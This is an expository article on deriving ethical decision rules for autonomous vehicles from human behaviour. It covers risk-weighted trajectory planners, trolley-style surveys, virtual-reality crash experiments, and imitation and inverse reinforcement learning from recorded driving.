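# Sourcing ethical decision rules for autonomous vehicles from human behaviour

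## What it means to take a car's ethics from people

An autonomous vehicle (AV) is a vehicle whose software does all the driving, at least in some conditions. Like any driver, an AV affects how likely other people are to get hurt. It can pass a cyclist closely or leave room, pull out ahead of an approaching car or wait, and on rare occasions it may be unable to avoid hitting someone. Its decision rule is whatever in the software determines which manoeuvre it makes. Somebody has to choose that rule, and some proposals take it from people. Engineers could copy what drivers do, ask the public what a car should do, or hold the car to the standard of an imagined careful driver. Other proposals start from moral philosophy or law and give human behaviour a smaller role.

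### Where the moral choice sits in the software

A trajectory is a path and the speed at each point along it, and much of automated driving consists of choosing between trajectories. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that does this in four steps. It samples many trajectories from the car's current position and estimates the risk each one poses to every road user nearby. It then sorts them into classes by validity, so that a trajectory above a "maximum acceptable risk" is available only when nothing better exists. As a result, the car may wait behind a bicycle instead of overtaking it. Finally, the planner gives each trajectory in the best available class a single score that adds up risk, discomfort and lost time. The car follows the trajectory with the lowest score for one time step, and then the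 planner repeats the process.

Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 (nobody hurt) to 1 (the worst possible injury). The planner estimates harm from the masses and speeds of the two parties and the angle and place of impact, using coefficients the researchers fitted to American crash records. They deliberately left out age, sex and other personal characteristics.

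The risk part of the cost has several terms, and each term has a weight. One term is the average risk across everyone in the scene. Another is the average difference between two people's risks, which is large when one person carries most of the danger. Keeping only those two gives

cost = *a* × (average risk) + *e* × (average difference in risk)

where *a* and *e* are the weights.

Suppose an AV is about to overtake a cyclist while a car approaches in the other lane. A close pass has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting the cyclist, who would suffer harm of 0.8. A wide pass cuts that chance to 1 in 5,000 but brings the AV nearer to the oncoming car, with a 1.2 in 1,000 chance of a collision that would do harm of 0.3 to the one person in each car. These figures are invented. Suppose also that hitting the cyclist would not injure the AV's passenger and that both passes are equally quick and comfortable.

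| In thousandths | Close pass | Wide pass |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the AV's passenger | 0 | 0.36 |
| Risk to the oncoming driver | 0 | 0.36 |
| Risk to the cyclist | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Average risk | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Average difference in risk | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Cost with *a* = 1, *e* = 0 | **0.27** | 0.29 |
| Cost with *a* = 1, *e* = 0.1 | 0.32 | **0.31** |

The car passes close to the cyclist when *e*, the weight on equality, is zero, and moves over once *e* rises above about 0.07. The road, the sensors and the predictions stay the same. An engineer cannot find the right value of *e* by measuring traffic, because *e* expresses how much extra overall danger is worth accepting to spread danger more fairly. Setting *e* to zero is also a judgement about that trade-off, and an engineer can make it without noticing.

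Simulations show the same thing at larger scale. Geisslinger and his co-authors ran 2,000 scenarios to compare a planner that weighted their principles equally with a "selfish" one that minimised only the AV's own risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the AV's risk stayed similar while risks to others fell, above all for pedestrians and cyclists. However, pedestrians and cyclists came to about as much simulated harm under both planners, which the researchers put down partly to the small number of accidents. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) used 683 scenarios to compare a planner that counted only the AV's risk with one that also counted the risk as other road users would face it. Under the second planner, the AV's own risk cost rose by 7.5 to 8.7%, and that of each other road user fell by 8.4 to 22.3%. At one T-junction,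 the first planner turned left ahead of the traffic, while the second waited. In both studies the simulated traffic did not react to the AV, so the direction of these effects is more trustworthy than their size.

As Tolksdorf and colleagues observe, the weights are currently set mostly by the designer. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the values open and call for a social consensus among road users. Someone must still set weights when a car is trained by trial and error. In *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), the cost that the system learns to keep low includes weights on average risk, equality and the worst-off person.

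### Crashes and ordinary driving

The debate began with crashes, and Goodall (2014) argued early on, in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, that even a perfectly functioning AV will sometimes crash. For example, a car waiting at a red light with vehicles on every side cannot escape a truck approaching from behind with a distracted driver. A human driver in trouble improvises, while an AV follows logic that somebody wrote months or years earlier, with time to think. Goodall concluded that in some crashes this logic has a moral component.

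The main example, adapted from a 2012 *New Yorker* post by Gary Marcus, puts an AV on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash but spares the bus. It can hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate crash for both. Or it can try to squeeze past, which will probably cause a severe crash for both but avoids a crash entirely if the bus moves back into its own lane. Goodall's simple formula for comparing these options multiplies the severity of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Estimating the probabilities is technically hard, but the moral difficulty is in deciding how to measure severity. If programmers measure it in repair bills, the car will choose to hit the cheaper vehicle. If they measure it in expected injuries, the car will hit a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than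 one without, which penalises the rider who took care.

Cases like this resemble the trolley problem, a thought experiment from the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson. A runaway trolley is heading for five people tied to the track, and you can pull a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Philosophers used the case to ask whether the number of lives settles what you should do, and whether killing is worse than letting die. With AVs it became a survey question. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2016) put choices between passengers and pedestrians to online participants, and the Moral Machine, a website from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later collected such choices worldwide. Its purpose, according to Prospect's *Driverless cars and a new kind of trolley problem*, was to sample global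 public opinion for ethical guidance. A forced-choice collision is an experimental case of this kind, in which every option harms someone and the participant must pick one.

Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, describe important differences between real driving and the trolley case. A car has to act on probabilities rather than certain deaths, and it has a continuous range of options rather than two. The trolley story also often omits how everyone got there, which may affect who should bear the risk. In their own example, which involves no crash, an AV drives between a truck and a cyclist. Moving towards the cyclist shifts risk onto the cyclist, and moving towards the truck shifts it onto the AV's passengers. The AV has to take some lateral position, so it has to divide the risk somehow. Decisions about speed and yielding also divide risk.

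Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, think that neither side of the older debate paid enough attention to both the probability and the severity of a collision. Ethicists fixed the probability at one and argued about severity, while engineers tried to minimise probability and paid severity less attention. Yet the manoeuvre with the lower probability of a collision can risk the more severe one. A utilitarian, who wants the most well-being overall, will prefer one certain death to two, but the choice is less clear between a one-half chance of one death and a one-third chance of two. Multiplying deaths by probability gives 0.5 expected deaths against 0.67 and favours the first option, though Krügel and Uhl note that utilitarianism does not commit anyone to handling uncertainty this way. Google and Waymo did adopt this method in a series of patents, which score each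 manoeuvre by the sum of its possible bad events, each multiplied by its probability.

Dietrich and Weisswange (2019), in *Distributive Justice as an Ethical Principle for Autonomous Vehicle Behavior*, go further and use different rules for the two kinds of situation. Where people face an immediate and significant chance of harm, they would minimise fatalities and forbid any distinction between persons, as Germany's official ethics commission also does. In all other situations, they treat the road as a shared good and ask how a car should divide safety, comfort and progress among the people using it. One can reject their rules and still accept that evidence about one kind of situation does not automatically apply to the other. For example, someone who says that a car should hit one person to spare five has not said how much room it should give a bicycle.

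### Conduct, judgement and standard

One reason to take a car's ethical rules from people is that written law leaves gaps. *How does the method change what we measure?*, a comparison of virtual-reality and text surveys, gives pedestrians as an example. Common sense puts the safety of a person on the pavement ahead of that of a person who steps into the street, but the law typically has no nuanced account of the ideas of consent and fairness behind that judgement.

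A car's ethics could be taken from people's conduct, their judgements or their standards. In the cyclist example, a researcher could measure the gap that drivers leave when they overtake, which is conduct, or what people do in a situation. Asking people what gap a car ought to leave would instead yield a judgement. The researcher could also look for the gap that people already require of one another, for instance in courtrooms and driving tests. That gap is a standard, and plenty of drivers may fall short of it on any given day.

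These sources can disagree. Goodall imagines a driver who shoves a neighbouring car into oncoming traffic to escape a collision, which is realistic behaviour but a poor model for a machine. People's judgements can also depend on the question they are asked. Bonnefon and colleagues' participants approved of AVs that would sacrifice their passengers for the greater good and wanted other people to buy them, but for themselves they preferred a car that protects its passengers at all costs. Krügel and Uhl found no such split for small everyday risks. They asked 1,807 people in Germany to position an AV between two other road users, where the middle position made a collision least likely. On average, participants moved the AV away from the car with more people in it, about equally whether or not they imagined themselves on board. In a follow-up, 92% knew that the middle was safest for them, so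 misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the result.

Designers must also decide how many people to take a car's ethics from. A reference person is a real or imagined individual whose conduct sets the standard for the machine, such as the car's owner or the "careful and competent driver" of British law. A reference population is a group whose combined conduct or judgements set it. Using a reference person means someone has to choose that person. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) raises this problem for virtue ethics, which judges an act by the character it shows. The obvious way to build a virtuous machine is to have it mimic a virtuous person, but it is unclear who should pick the role model. Using a population means combining different people's behaviour, and a simple average can fail. If half of all drivers steer left around an obstacle and half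 steer right, a car that follows the average drives straight into it. Someone must also decide whether the population includes only drivers or also the cyclists they overtake.

### Rules from a theory and rules from examples

An engineer who trusts a moral theory can write the car's decision rule from it. Utilitarianism holds that the right act produces the greatest total well-being. Deontological ethics holds that an act is right when it respects certain duties and rights, even if breaking them would produce more well-being. Contractualism holds that the right principles are those that people would agree to as terms for living together, or that nobody could reasonably reject.

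Each theory has a rough counterpart in the planner. The average-risk term is utilitarian. A duty can become a constraint, which assigns infinite cost to an outcome, though Dietrich and Weisswange observe that this gives no guidance once every option endangers a life. The contractualist counterpart is maximin, the rule of making the worst outcome as mild as possible. The philosopher Derek Leben has argued that self-interested people would choose this rule if they did not know which crash victim they would be.

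These rules give bad results when used alone. Geisslinger and colleagues describe a choice between a 1% chance of maximal harm to one person and the certainty of almost maximal harm to any number of people. Maximin, if applied only to the size of the worst harm, selects the second. A pure equality rule is no better, since it ranks two certain deaths above a tiny risk that falls on only one person. Geisslinger and colleagues propose combining the principles, which requires weights again. They suggest studying users' moral intuitions to set those weights, at least where owners may choose their own settings.

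The other route is to learn the rule from examples. Goodall compares ethics with translation, where programs that learned from texts came to outperform programs built on experts' grammar rules. Goodall also mentions an early self-driving project at Carnegie Mellon University whose neural network learned to steer after watching a human driver for two minutes. Learning helps where people can recognise good conduct but cannot state the rules for it. However, the system learns whatever the examples contain. Geisslinger and colleagues write that observing people teaches an AV what is common, which may not be ethical. Tolmeijer and colleagues add that a learned rule may fail in situations unlike its training data, while a written rule can lose or distort the underlying theory when it is coded.

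Most proposals mix the two routes. Goodall proposes starting with written rules that almost everyone accepts, such as preferring injury to death, and later letting a network learn within those bounds from actions that people have scored without time pressure. Dietrich and Weisswange take their rule for dividing up the road from the philosopher John Rawls, but they use data on regular human driving to fit the underlying cost functions, which determine, for instance, how sharply cost rises as the gap to another car shrinks. A designer can therefore start from theory and still use human conduct to set the parameters. The positions differ more in what authority they give human data than in whether they use it.

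Some researchers want AVs to reproduce what people do in simulated collisions, and others would train them on recordings of everyday driving. A third group would aggregate what the public says a car should do. British law and United Nations rules use an imagined careful and competent driver as a safety standard. Other proposals would have the car follow its owner, an expert or a person others admire. Critics of all these approaches argue that moral theory or law should come first, with human data as a check. The disagreements are about whether conduct can show what ought to be done (the is-ought problem), whether the experiments measure moral views at all, and whose conduct or judgement may bind everyone on the road, including people who never agreed to it.

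## Copying what people do in simulated collisions

The most direct way to base a car's rule on human behaviour is to put people in a simulated crash, record which way they steer and fit a model to their choices. Cognitive scientists at Osnabrück University in Germany have developed this approach in detail. They start from the observation that moral responses depend heavily on context. In the trolley case, most people say they would pull the switch. Only a minority say they would push a stranger off a footbridge if that were the only way to stop the trolley, though the same number of people would be saved and killed. People also respond differently to the footbridge case in virtual reality than on paper.

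Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, conclude that no moral intuition holds regardless of context. Psychologists are also far from a complete theory of moral judgement that could be programmed into a car. Modelling one narrow kind of situation is more realistic, so Sütfeld and colleagues propose building the rule for each context from human decisions made in that context. For unavoidable collisions, the context is a driver's seat, a road and very little time, all of which virtual reality can simulate without hurting anyone. Such collisions are rare, but the rule still matters because millions of cars may run the same software, so a situation that one driver will almost certainly never face becomes likely somewhere in the fleet.

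### The driving experiment

The 105 participants, mostly university students or visitors to a philosophy conference, wore a headset and sat at the wheel of a virtual car on a suburban road. Fog hid the road ahead until two obstacles appeared, one in each lane. The car had no brake, but participants could change lanes with the arrow keys until about 15 metres before impact. The scene froze just before the collision. The researchers drew the obstacles from a set of 17 that included inanimate objects, animals, single people and groups. They also used an empty lane as an eighteenth option, to check for mistakes. Each participant had nine trials with 4 seconds to choose and nine with 1 second.

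Nine trials are too few to model one person's values, so the researchers pooled everyone's choices. They excluded one person who misunderstood the task and three whose choices went against the model's predictions more than half the time, which left 909 trials in each condition. Excluding those three is awkward in a study of what people value, because they disagreed most with everyone else. But three people are too few to have raised the model's accuracy by more than about three percentage points.

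### One number for each victim

A value-of-life model gives each possible victim one number and predicts choices from the differences. Sütfeld and colleagues used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a choice between two options:

probability of driving left = 1 / (1 + e^(−*X*))

*X* = value of the right obstacle − value of the left obstacle + starting-lane term + lane-preference term

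Driving left means hitting whatever is in the left lane, so the probability of going left rises with the value of the obstacle on the right. If *X* is zero, the predicted probability of going left is 50%. The starting-lane term captures any reluctance to change lanes, and the lane-preference term captures a general preference for the left or right lane.

The researchers called this the obstacle model and compared it with two alternatives. The pairing model has a separate number for each of the 153 possible pairs, such as boy and woman, so it can represent circular preferences. When participants had 4 seconds to choose, for example, it ranked the goat above the boar, the boar above the deer and the deer above the goat, which no single scale can reproduce. The cluster model has only five values, for an empty lane, objects, animals, single humans and groups.

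| | Pairing model | Obstacle model | Cluster model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 155 | 20 | 7 |
| Accuracy, 4 seconds | 89.3% | 91.6% | 91.2% |
| BIC, 4 seconds | 1,349 | 557 | 497 |
| Accuracy, 1 second | 78.8% | 80.8% | 80.5% |
| BIC, 1 second | 1,564 | 771 | 691 |

Accuracy is the share of choices a model predicted correctly in trials not used to fit it. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) measures how badly a model fits and adds a penalty for each parameter, so a lower score is better. With 909 trials, the penalty is about 6.8 per parameter, which totals roughly 1,056 for the pairing model and 136 for the obstacle model.

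Sütfeld and colleagues conclude from the comparison that a one-dimensional scale can adequately capture these decisions. The result favours the simpler model, but the test was weak. The 909 trials were spread over 153 pairs, or about six per pair. With so little data for each pair, the more complex model would probably have done worse even if people did have preferences about particular pairs.

The researchers had expected distinctions within categories, such as age, to improve the predictions, but rejected that hypothesis. The cluster model, which treats every single human as equally valuable, did about as well as a model that ranks them, and had a lower BIC. Most random pairs from this set come from two different categories, so a model can score highly by predicting that people spare humans before animals and animals before objects. The 91% is therefore much less informative about choices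 between two people, which are the cases that people argue about.

### A boy, a man and a woman

The obstacle model still gives values for individual people. With 4 seconds to choose, the boy's value was 2.76 and the man's was 2.12. The difference is 0.64, and 1 / (1 + e^(−0.64)) is 0.655, so if the lane terms are ignored, the model predicts that drivers will spare the boy rather than the man 65.5% of the time.

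The woman's value was 1.79, slightly below the man's, so the model predicts that drivers who must hit one of the two will sacrifice the man 41.8% of the time. Participants who faced this choice sacrificed the man in four cases out of five. The two figures can differ because the model estimates each obstacle's value from all its pairings, including those with animals and objects. If people apply a consideration only when choosing between a man and a woman, a single scale cannot represent it.

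Five cases are weak evidence by themselves. If the model were right, a result at least this lopsided would still occur about one time in ten, and Sütfeld and colleagues warn against reading much into it. However, their follow-up study, *How does the method change what we measure?*, found a considerable preference for sparing women in two further samples, of 85 and 93 people, so the 2017 values probably had the man and the woman in the wrong order.

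This kind of error matters more in a car than in a psychology paper. Given a predicted 58 to 42 split, a car that always hits the lower-valued obstacle would hit the woman every time. To reproduce the split, the car would have to choose at random in those proportions, and there is no obvious reason to want that.

### What happens with less time

A driver who hits an obstacle when the other lane is empty has almost certainly made a mistake. This happened in 2.8% of the relevant trials when drivers had 4 seconds and in 12.0% when they had 1 second. The range of fitted values was half as wide with 1 second, and a statistical test showed that the two conditions needed separate sets of values (p = 0.037). Participants also changed lanes more often with 1 second, whereas people who ran out of time would have stayed in their lane. With 4 seconds, the fitted term implies a slight reluctance to change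 lanes, with a driver facing two equally valued obstacles staying put about 62% of the time, but this reluctance disappeared with 1 second.

Time pressure may have weakened people's preferences, or it may just have made them press the wrong key. Mistakes alone would lower the highest accuracy any model could reach by 9 points, from about 97% to 88%. The obstacle model's accuracy fell by 11 points, so mistakes could explain most of the change, though Sütfeld and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right. The follow-up study, with limits of 1.2 to 1.6 seconds, also found weaker preferences about age, but it did not show whether people misidentified the victims or ran out of time to think. Limits of about 4 seconds made no clear difference compared with unlimited time.

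The Osnabrück researchers conclude that an algorithm may be preferable to a human under high time pressure, because people choose inconsistently even with a full second to decide and real emergencies usually allow much less. This fits awkwardly with their argument for matching the context. Extreme haste is part of the context of a crash, but the case for the value-of-life model rests mainly on the 4-second trials, which lack it. Matching the context more closely would bring in more mistakes. If designers instead remove the haste and keep the road and the driver's seat, they need a reason for deciding which features of the context count, and they cannot get one from the experiment.

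Later simulator studies show that much of what drivers do under time pressure is poor driving. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025), a review of 29 papers, describes a study of 32 drivers who had 2 seconds to react. Only 43% steered to hit one pedestrian instead of five. When the alternative was to hit nobody, only 62.5% avoided the five, and the other 37.5% cannot plausibly have been expressing a moral view.

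Wang, Miller and Zhang (2025), in *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas*, had 31 American undergraduates approach a bus and a truck in the oncoming lane, one of which pulled out in front of them. Students made what the researchers classed as the utilitarian choice 44% of the time when the vehicles came into view 4 seconds away, 74% at 5 seconds and 61% at 7, so the share did not rise steadily with more time. They also swerved right about twice as often as left, which Wang and colleagues suggest may be an instinctive response for people who drive on the right. In a model fitted to choices like these, a steering habit could easily look like a moral preference. The lane terms in the Osnabrück formula are meant to separate the two, and they can because the experiment balanced which obstacle appeared on which side.

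### Numbers, age, pavements and the driver's own life

In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) used a similar set-up, also at Osnabrück, to test more of the factors that people raise in arguments about crashes. They recruited 216 people and analysed the choices of 189, whose average age was 24. Some of the others had dropped out because of nausea or because they disagreed with the experiment. Participants had 4 seconds to choose a lane, and all the victims were male so that gender would not affect the results.

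The number of people in each lane had the clearest effect. With one man in one lane and two in the other, only 7 of the 189 participants hit the two. Twelve hit a group of four, and 7 hit a group of six. Participants also tended to spare the younger person when choosing between a child, an adult and an old man. To check that participants were not just avoiding smaller figures, the researchers added a kneeling adult as tall as the child, and participants still favoured the child. Posture also made some difference, since participants hit a standing adult more often than a kneeling one.

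The researchers placed one man on the pavement and between two and seven in the street. Most participants drove onto the pavement to save the larger group, and did so most consistently when it had three or more people. The researchers had expected them to protect people on the pavement, who had stayed out of the traffic. When the people in the street were children and those on the pavement were adults, most participants still spared the children.

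The choices of Faulhaber's participants conflict with at least one official view. According to a press release about the other Osnabrück experiment, Medical Xpress' *Self-driving cars may soon be able to make moral and ethical decisions* (2017), Germany's ethical principles would treat a child who runs into the road as partly responsible for the danger, so an adult on the footpath would have a stronger claim to protection. The planner built by Geisslinger and colleagues includes a similar responsibility term, which gives less weight to risks borne by the people who caused them. A car that copied Faulhaber's participants would give people on the footpath little of this extra protection. However, the figures in the street were already standing there when the fog cleared, so participants could not see whether anyone had been careless. We can therefore conclude that location mattered little to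 them, but not how much fault would have mattered.

In the last part of the experiment, one lane ended in a chasm and the other held between two and seven adults. Willingness to drive off the edge rose with the size of the group and then levelled off, and the best-fitting curve put the switch point between four and five people. This figure is the average of a divided group, not the number of lives for which a typical person will die. Faulhaber and colleagues write that about half the participants were consistently willing to die to save one person, although the smallest group they describe in this part was two. A companion paper from the same project, *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* (2018), found 70% willing when the group numbered five to seven, according to a review by Pucci and Gagliardi. Results elsewhere vary widely. Pucci and Gagliardi also list a study of 15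 people in which nobody chose self-sacrifice, and one of 40 people who accepted certain death in slightly more than half the scenarios.

The car in Faulhaber's experiment travelled at a constant 36 km/h, and some participants said afterwards that this was too slow to kill anyone. Someone who believed this could steer into the group instead of over the cliff, expecting injuries but no deaths. The experiment recorded which lane people chose but not what they thought would happen there, so this choice would be counted as sacrificing several others to survive, even though the participant expected it to kill nobody. The same doubt affects the results on age, as Faulhaber and colleagues acknowledge, because participants may have spared children partly because they believed a child is more likely to die when hit.

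### Putting the numbers into a car

In the simplest design, a car that cannot avoid a collision would look up the value of whatever lies in each path and take the path with the lowest. Real cases involve uncertainty, so the values would have to work together with probabilities. A planner that already calculates each person's risk could multiply it by that person's value:

cost of a manoeuvre = sum over everyone affected of (value × probability × harm)

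The driver's willingness to die would affect a different setting, the weight given to the passenger's risk. The planner built by Tolksdorf and colleagues has an "altruistic" option that counts only the risk to others.

Sütfeld and colleagues illustrate why some scale of values seems necessary with a car that will almost certainly kill a dog unless it makes a manoeuvre that has a 5% chance of injuring a person. Suppose that the dog's chance of being hit is 95% and that the two harms are equally severe. Under the formula above, the car should save the dog only if a human is worth less than 19 dogs. Most people would presumably put the ratio far higher, but the experiment did not measure it. If 99 people in 100 spare the human when either victim would certainly die if hit, the fitted values differ by about 4.6, whether those people think a human is worth twenty dogs or twenty thousand. The values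 measure how reliably people prefer one victim to another, but the formula requires a measure of how much more they value that victim. The zero point is also arbitrary, since adding 10 to every value would leave the model's predictions unchanged but alter any calculation that multiplies values by probabilities.

To find such trade-offs, researchers have to vary the risks. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) had participants program a car that could hit a wall, endangering the driver, or continue towards five pedestrians. They used a slider to set how high the pedestrians' risk had to be before the car turned into the wall, for driver risks from 10% to 90%. A planner can use such a threshold directly. In another experiment in the paper, participants chose to protect the pedestrians more often after learning that other people had done the same, so the thresholds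 partly depend on what people think is normal.

In another use of values, *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) gives each road user a "valence", a number for how strong that person's moral claim is, and combines it with expected harm only in dilemma situations. Under one setting, the car protects the road user with the highest valence until its own collision would become severe. Under another, it protects itself until the danger to someone with a higher valence becomes severe. Somebody still has to choose the setting, and the same valences can produce quite different driving depending on that choice.

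Keeling (2017), in a commentary on *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, objected that snap decisions in a simulator cannot settle what a car ought to do. The Osnabrück researchers replied in *Response* (Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues, 2018) that designers can read the numbers in a model fitted to human decisions and therefore edit them. In their proposal, law or moral theory would set the higher-level rules, and designers would change or delete any fitted values that break them. Human data would supply starting values where a rule gives only a direction, for instance that animals count for something but less than people.

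A designer who followed Germany's ethics commission would give the boy, the man and the woman the same value. The cluster model already does this, which lowers its accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. Equal values make the proposal easier to accept, but they also reduce what the data contribute. The main result still used from the 2017 experiment would be the ordering of people, animals and objects, which a designer could have written down without it. Choices between two certain collisions cannot provide the quantities that are hard to write down, such as how much risk to a person is worth taking to save a dog.

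### Larger datasets, learned rewards and smaller stakes

One way to improve this kind of model when data are scarce is to use a larger dataset, such as the Moral Machine's. In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) used that dataset and machine learning to improve a simple choice model step by step. They wanted a model that predicts well and that people can still interpret.

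*The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) uses essentially the Osnabrück formula to train a driving program. Two raters with no training in ethics compared pairs of simulated responses to a coming collision and picked the more ethical one. The researchers fitted a score to each action, so that the difference between two scores predicts which action a rater will prefer, and then rewarded the program for high-scoring actions. The program chose the action with the fewest casualties in 42.5% of test cases, while a version trained without the raters did so in 90.3%.

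Mbrice and colleagues attribute the gap to the raters' preference for self-sacrifice and inaction over redirecting harm. With only two raters, the result is weak evidence about people in general, and part of the gap looks like a training failure. The program never swerved left, although doing so would have minimised casualties in half of the 200 scenarios, and the paper's training curves show that the learned scores overfit noise in the ratings.

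Other researchers have moved away from fatal crashes. NC State's *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make 'Moral' Decisions?* (2025) describes a technique for studying moral decisions in driving, with the goal of training AV software on the results. In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), also from NC State, point out that simulator studies have dealt almost entirely with life and death, while most driving consists of merging, changing lanes and approaching junctions. They showed people ordinary traffic scenes and varied the driver's character, whether the driver obeyed the rules and whether a collision followed. Character had the strongest and most consistent effect on how acceptable people found the driving. In a sample of 457 professional ethicists, those who favoured different moral theories tended to agree about the scenes. However, participants in the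 study judged someone else's driving and did not drive themselves.

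## Learning from recorded everyday driving

Recordings of ordinary traffic, unlike simulated collisions, can show how much delay a driver will accept to give a cyclist more room, because drivers make that trade-off every day with real people around them. Developers already use such recordings on a large scale, so human driving shapes how some AVs merge, yield and overtake, whether or not anyone has argued that it should.

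### Record, fit, act

Imitation learning trains a driving system to reproduce recorded human driving. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a very large research use of this method at the AV company Waymo. The researchers started with 447,000 hours of driving by safety drivers, the people who sit at the wheel of test vehicles, and left out every mile the software had driven. They drew 59.8 million half-minute segments from these recordings and turned them into 541 million training examples.

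In each example, the model receives five seconds of a scene, including the road layout, the traffic lights, and the position, speed and size of the road users. It then predicts the next eleven seconds as a series of small movements. For each movement,

error = −log(probability the model gave to the movement that actually followed)

If the driver braked, the error is 0.22 if the model had given braking a probability of 80%, and 2.30 if it had given it 10%. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average error. The error does not depend on whether the recorded movement was legal, considerate or safe.

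To drive, the model generates many possible trajectories. In Waymo's simulations, the planner picked the one closest on average to all the others, with an adjustable bonus for progress along the route. The car followed it for a tenth of a second, and then the planner repeated the process. Picking one trajectory instead of averaging them helps keep the car from steering down the middle when some trajectories go left and others go right.

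Baniodeh and colleagues also used the human driver to judge success. They counted a simulated run as a failure if the car caused a collision or travelled significantly further or less far than the human driver had. A car that waited for a pedestrian could therefore fail if the human driver had hurried past.

Systems that turn camera images directly into steering and braking now usually start by imitating human drivers. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TerraTransfer*, describe the standard method as large-scale imitation of logged human driving followed by some kind of fine-tuning. NVIDIA has tested one such system, *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), on city roads. It learns to predict a car's path over about the next six seconds, along with a written reason for the manoeuvre. NVIDIA then refines it with reinforcement learning, in which the system tries different outputs and adjusts to earn a higher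 score.

### Inferring what drivers care about

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a utility function that would make the recorded driving optimal, or close to it. A designer lists features that might matter to drivers, such as delay, comfort and distance from other vehicles. The algorithm then finds the feature weights that make the recorded choices most probable. A common version assumes that the probability of a manoeuvre is proportional to e^(utility), so drivers usually choose the better option but sometimes a worse one.

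Suppose drivers can pass a cyclist immediately with 1 metre to spare, or wait and pass with 1.5 metres. In invented recordings, 73% of drivers wait when waiting takes one second, and 50% wait when it takes three. The even split implies that they value the extra half metre as much as saving three seconds. In a logistic model of their choices, the 73% then gives each second a weight of 0.5 and the half metre a weight of 1.5, because 1 / (1 + e^(−(1.5 − 0.5))) = 0.73. A planner can directly use this trade-off between time and clearance, which the Osnabrück experiments could not have supplied.

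The method can only weight features that the designer thought to list. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* describes two drivers who will clear a merge point with 0.2 metres between them if neither changes speed. A model that maximises utility would hold its speed unless the designer had included a preference for larger gaps. Real drivers merging at low speed on Dutch motorways kept average headways of at least 12.6 metres, including the length of the car in front. *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* points out that game-theoretic models of merging also assume that people are rational maximisers.

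The trade of three seconds for half a metre reflects how much drivers value the cyclist's space. The cyclist might think that space is worth thirty seconds. This is also a moral gap in the method, because recordings of drivers contain no evidence of how cyclists value it.

### How much another driver's time counts

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, combined inverse reinforcement learning with social value orientation, a measure psychologists use for how people divide rewards between themselves and someone else. It is an angle, φ, which sets two weights:

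utility = cos φ × (own reward) + sin φ × (other driver's reward)

Suppose letting another car merge delays a driver by 2 seconds and saves the other driver 5. The utility of yielding is −2 cos φ + 5 sin φ, which is positive when tan φ is greater than 0.4. The driver therefore yields if φ exceeds about 22 degrees.

| Orientation | φ | Utility of yielding | Yields? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | −45° | −4.9 | No |
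| Egoistic | 0° | −2.0 | No |
| Break-even point | 21.8° | 0 | Indifferent |
| Prosocial | 45° | 2.1 | Yes |
| Altruistic | 90° | 5.0 | Yes |

Schwarting and colleagues tested the model on 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101. Their baseline treated other cars as obstacles that keep to their lanes. A model in which drivers react to one another but care only about themselves reduced the error in predicted positions by 5%. Giving each driver the best-fitting fixed angle reduced it by 18%, and re-estimating the angle throughout the merge reduced it by 25%.

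This is good evidence that allowing for different driving styles improves prediction, but weaker evidence that φ measures concern for others. In one merge, the driver who had to make room appeared egoistic at two seconds, more prosocial at five, when the car dropped back, and egoistic again once the merge was over. A person's values presumably do not change twice in a few seconds, so φ may do little more than describe the braking. *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) raises the related difficulty that some rewards do not belong to just one driver, since a driver who brakes to avoid a collision protects both.

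The recordings also do not determine the AV's own angle, which is chosen in a separate step of the algorithm. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that the user could set it or that it could vary with the situation, and they note that a prosocial angle may be desirable for a cooperative AV. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) applies the same formula to a car meeting a pedestrian and considers only angles from 0 to 90 degrees, because its designers wanted the car to yield where necessary. Rong, Wu and colleagues also build on the model in *Smart prediction-planning algorithm for connected and autonomous vehicle* (2025). In this approach, data on human conduct mostly help the car predict other people, and a designer decides how generous the car should be.

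### The case for copying

Schwarting and colleagues argue that an AV should drive as much like a human as possible so that other people can predict it. They cite an analysis of Californian crashes involving AVs, in 57% of which a human driver had hit the AV from behind, but this figure has no comparison group. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, cite a more useful figure from later work by Goodall, who found that other vehicles rear-ended AVs at 4.8 times the rate for human-driven cars. Goodall suspected that this was partly due to where and when AVs stop at junctions.

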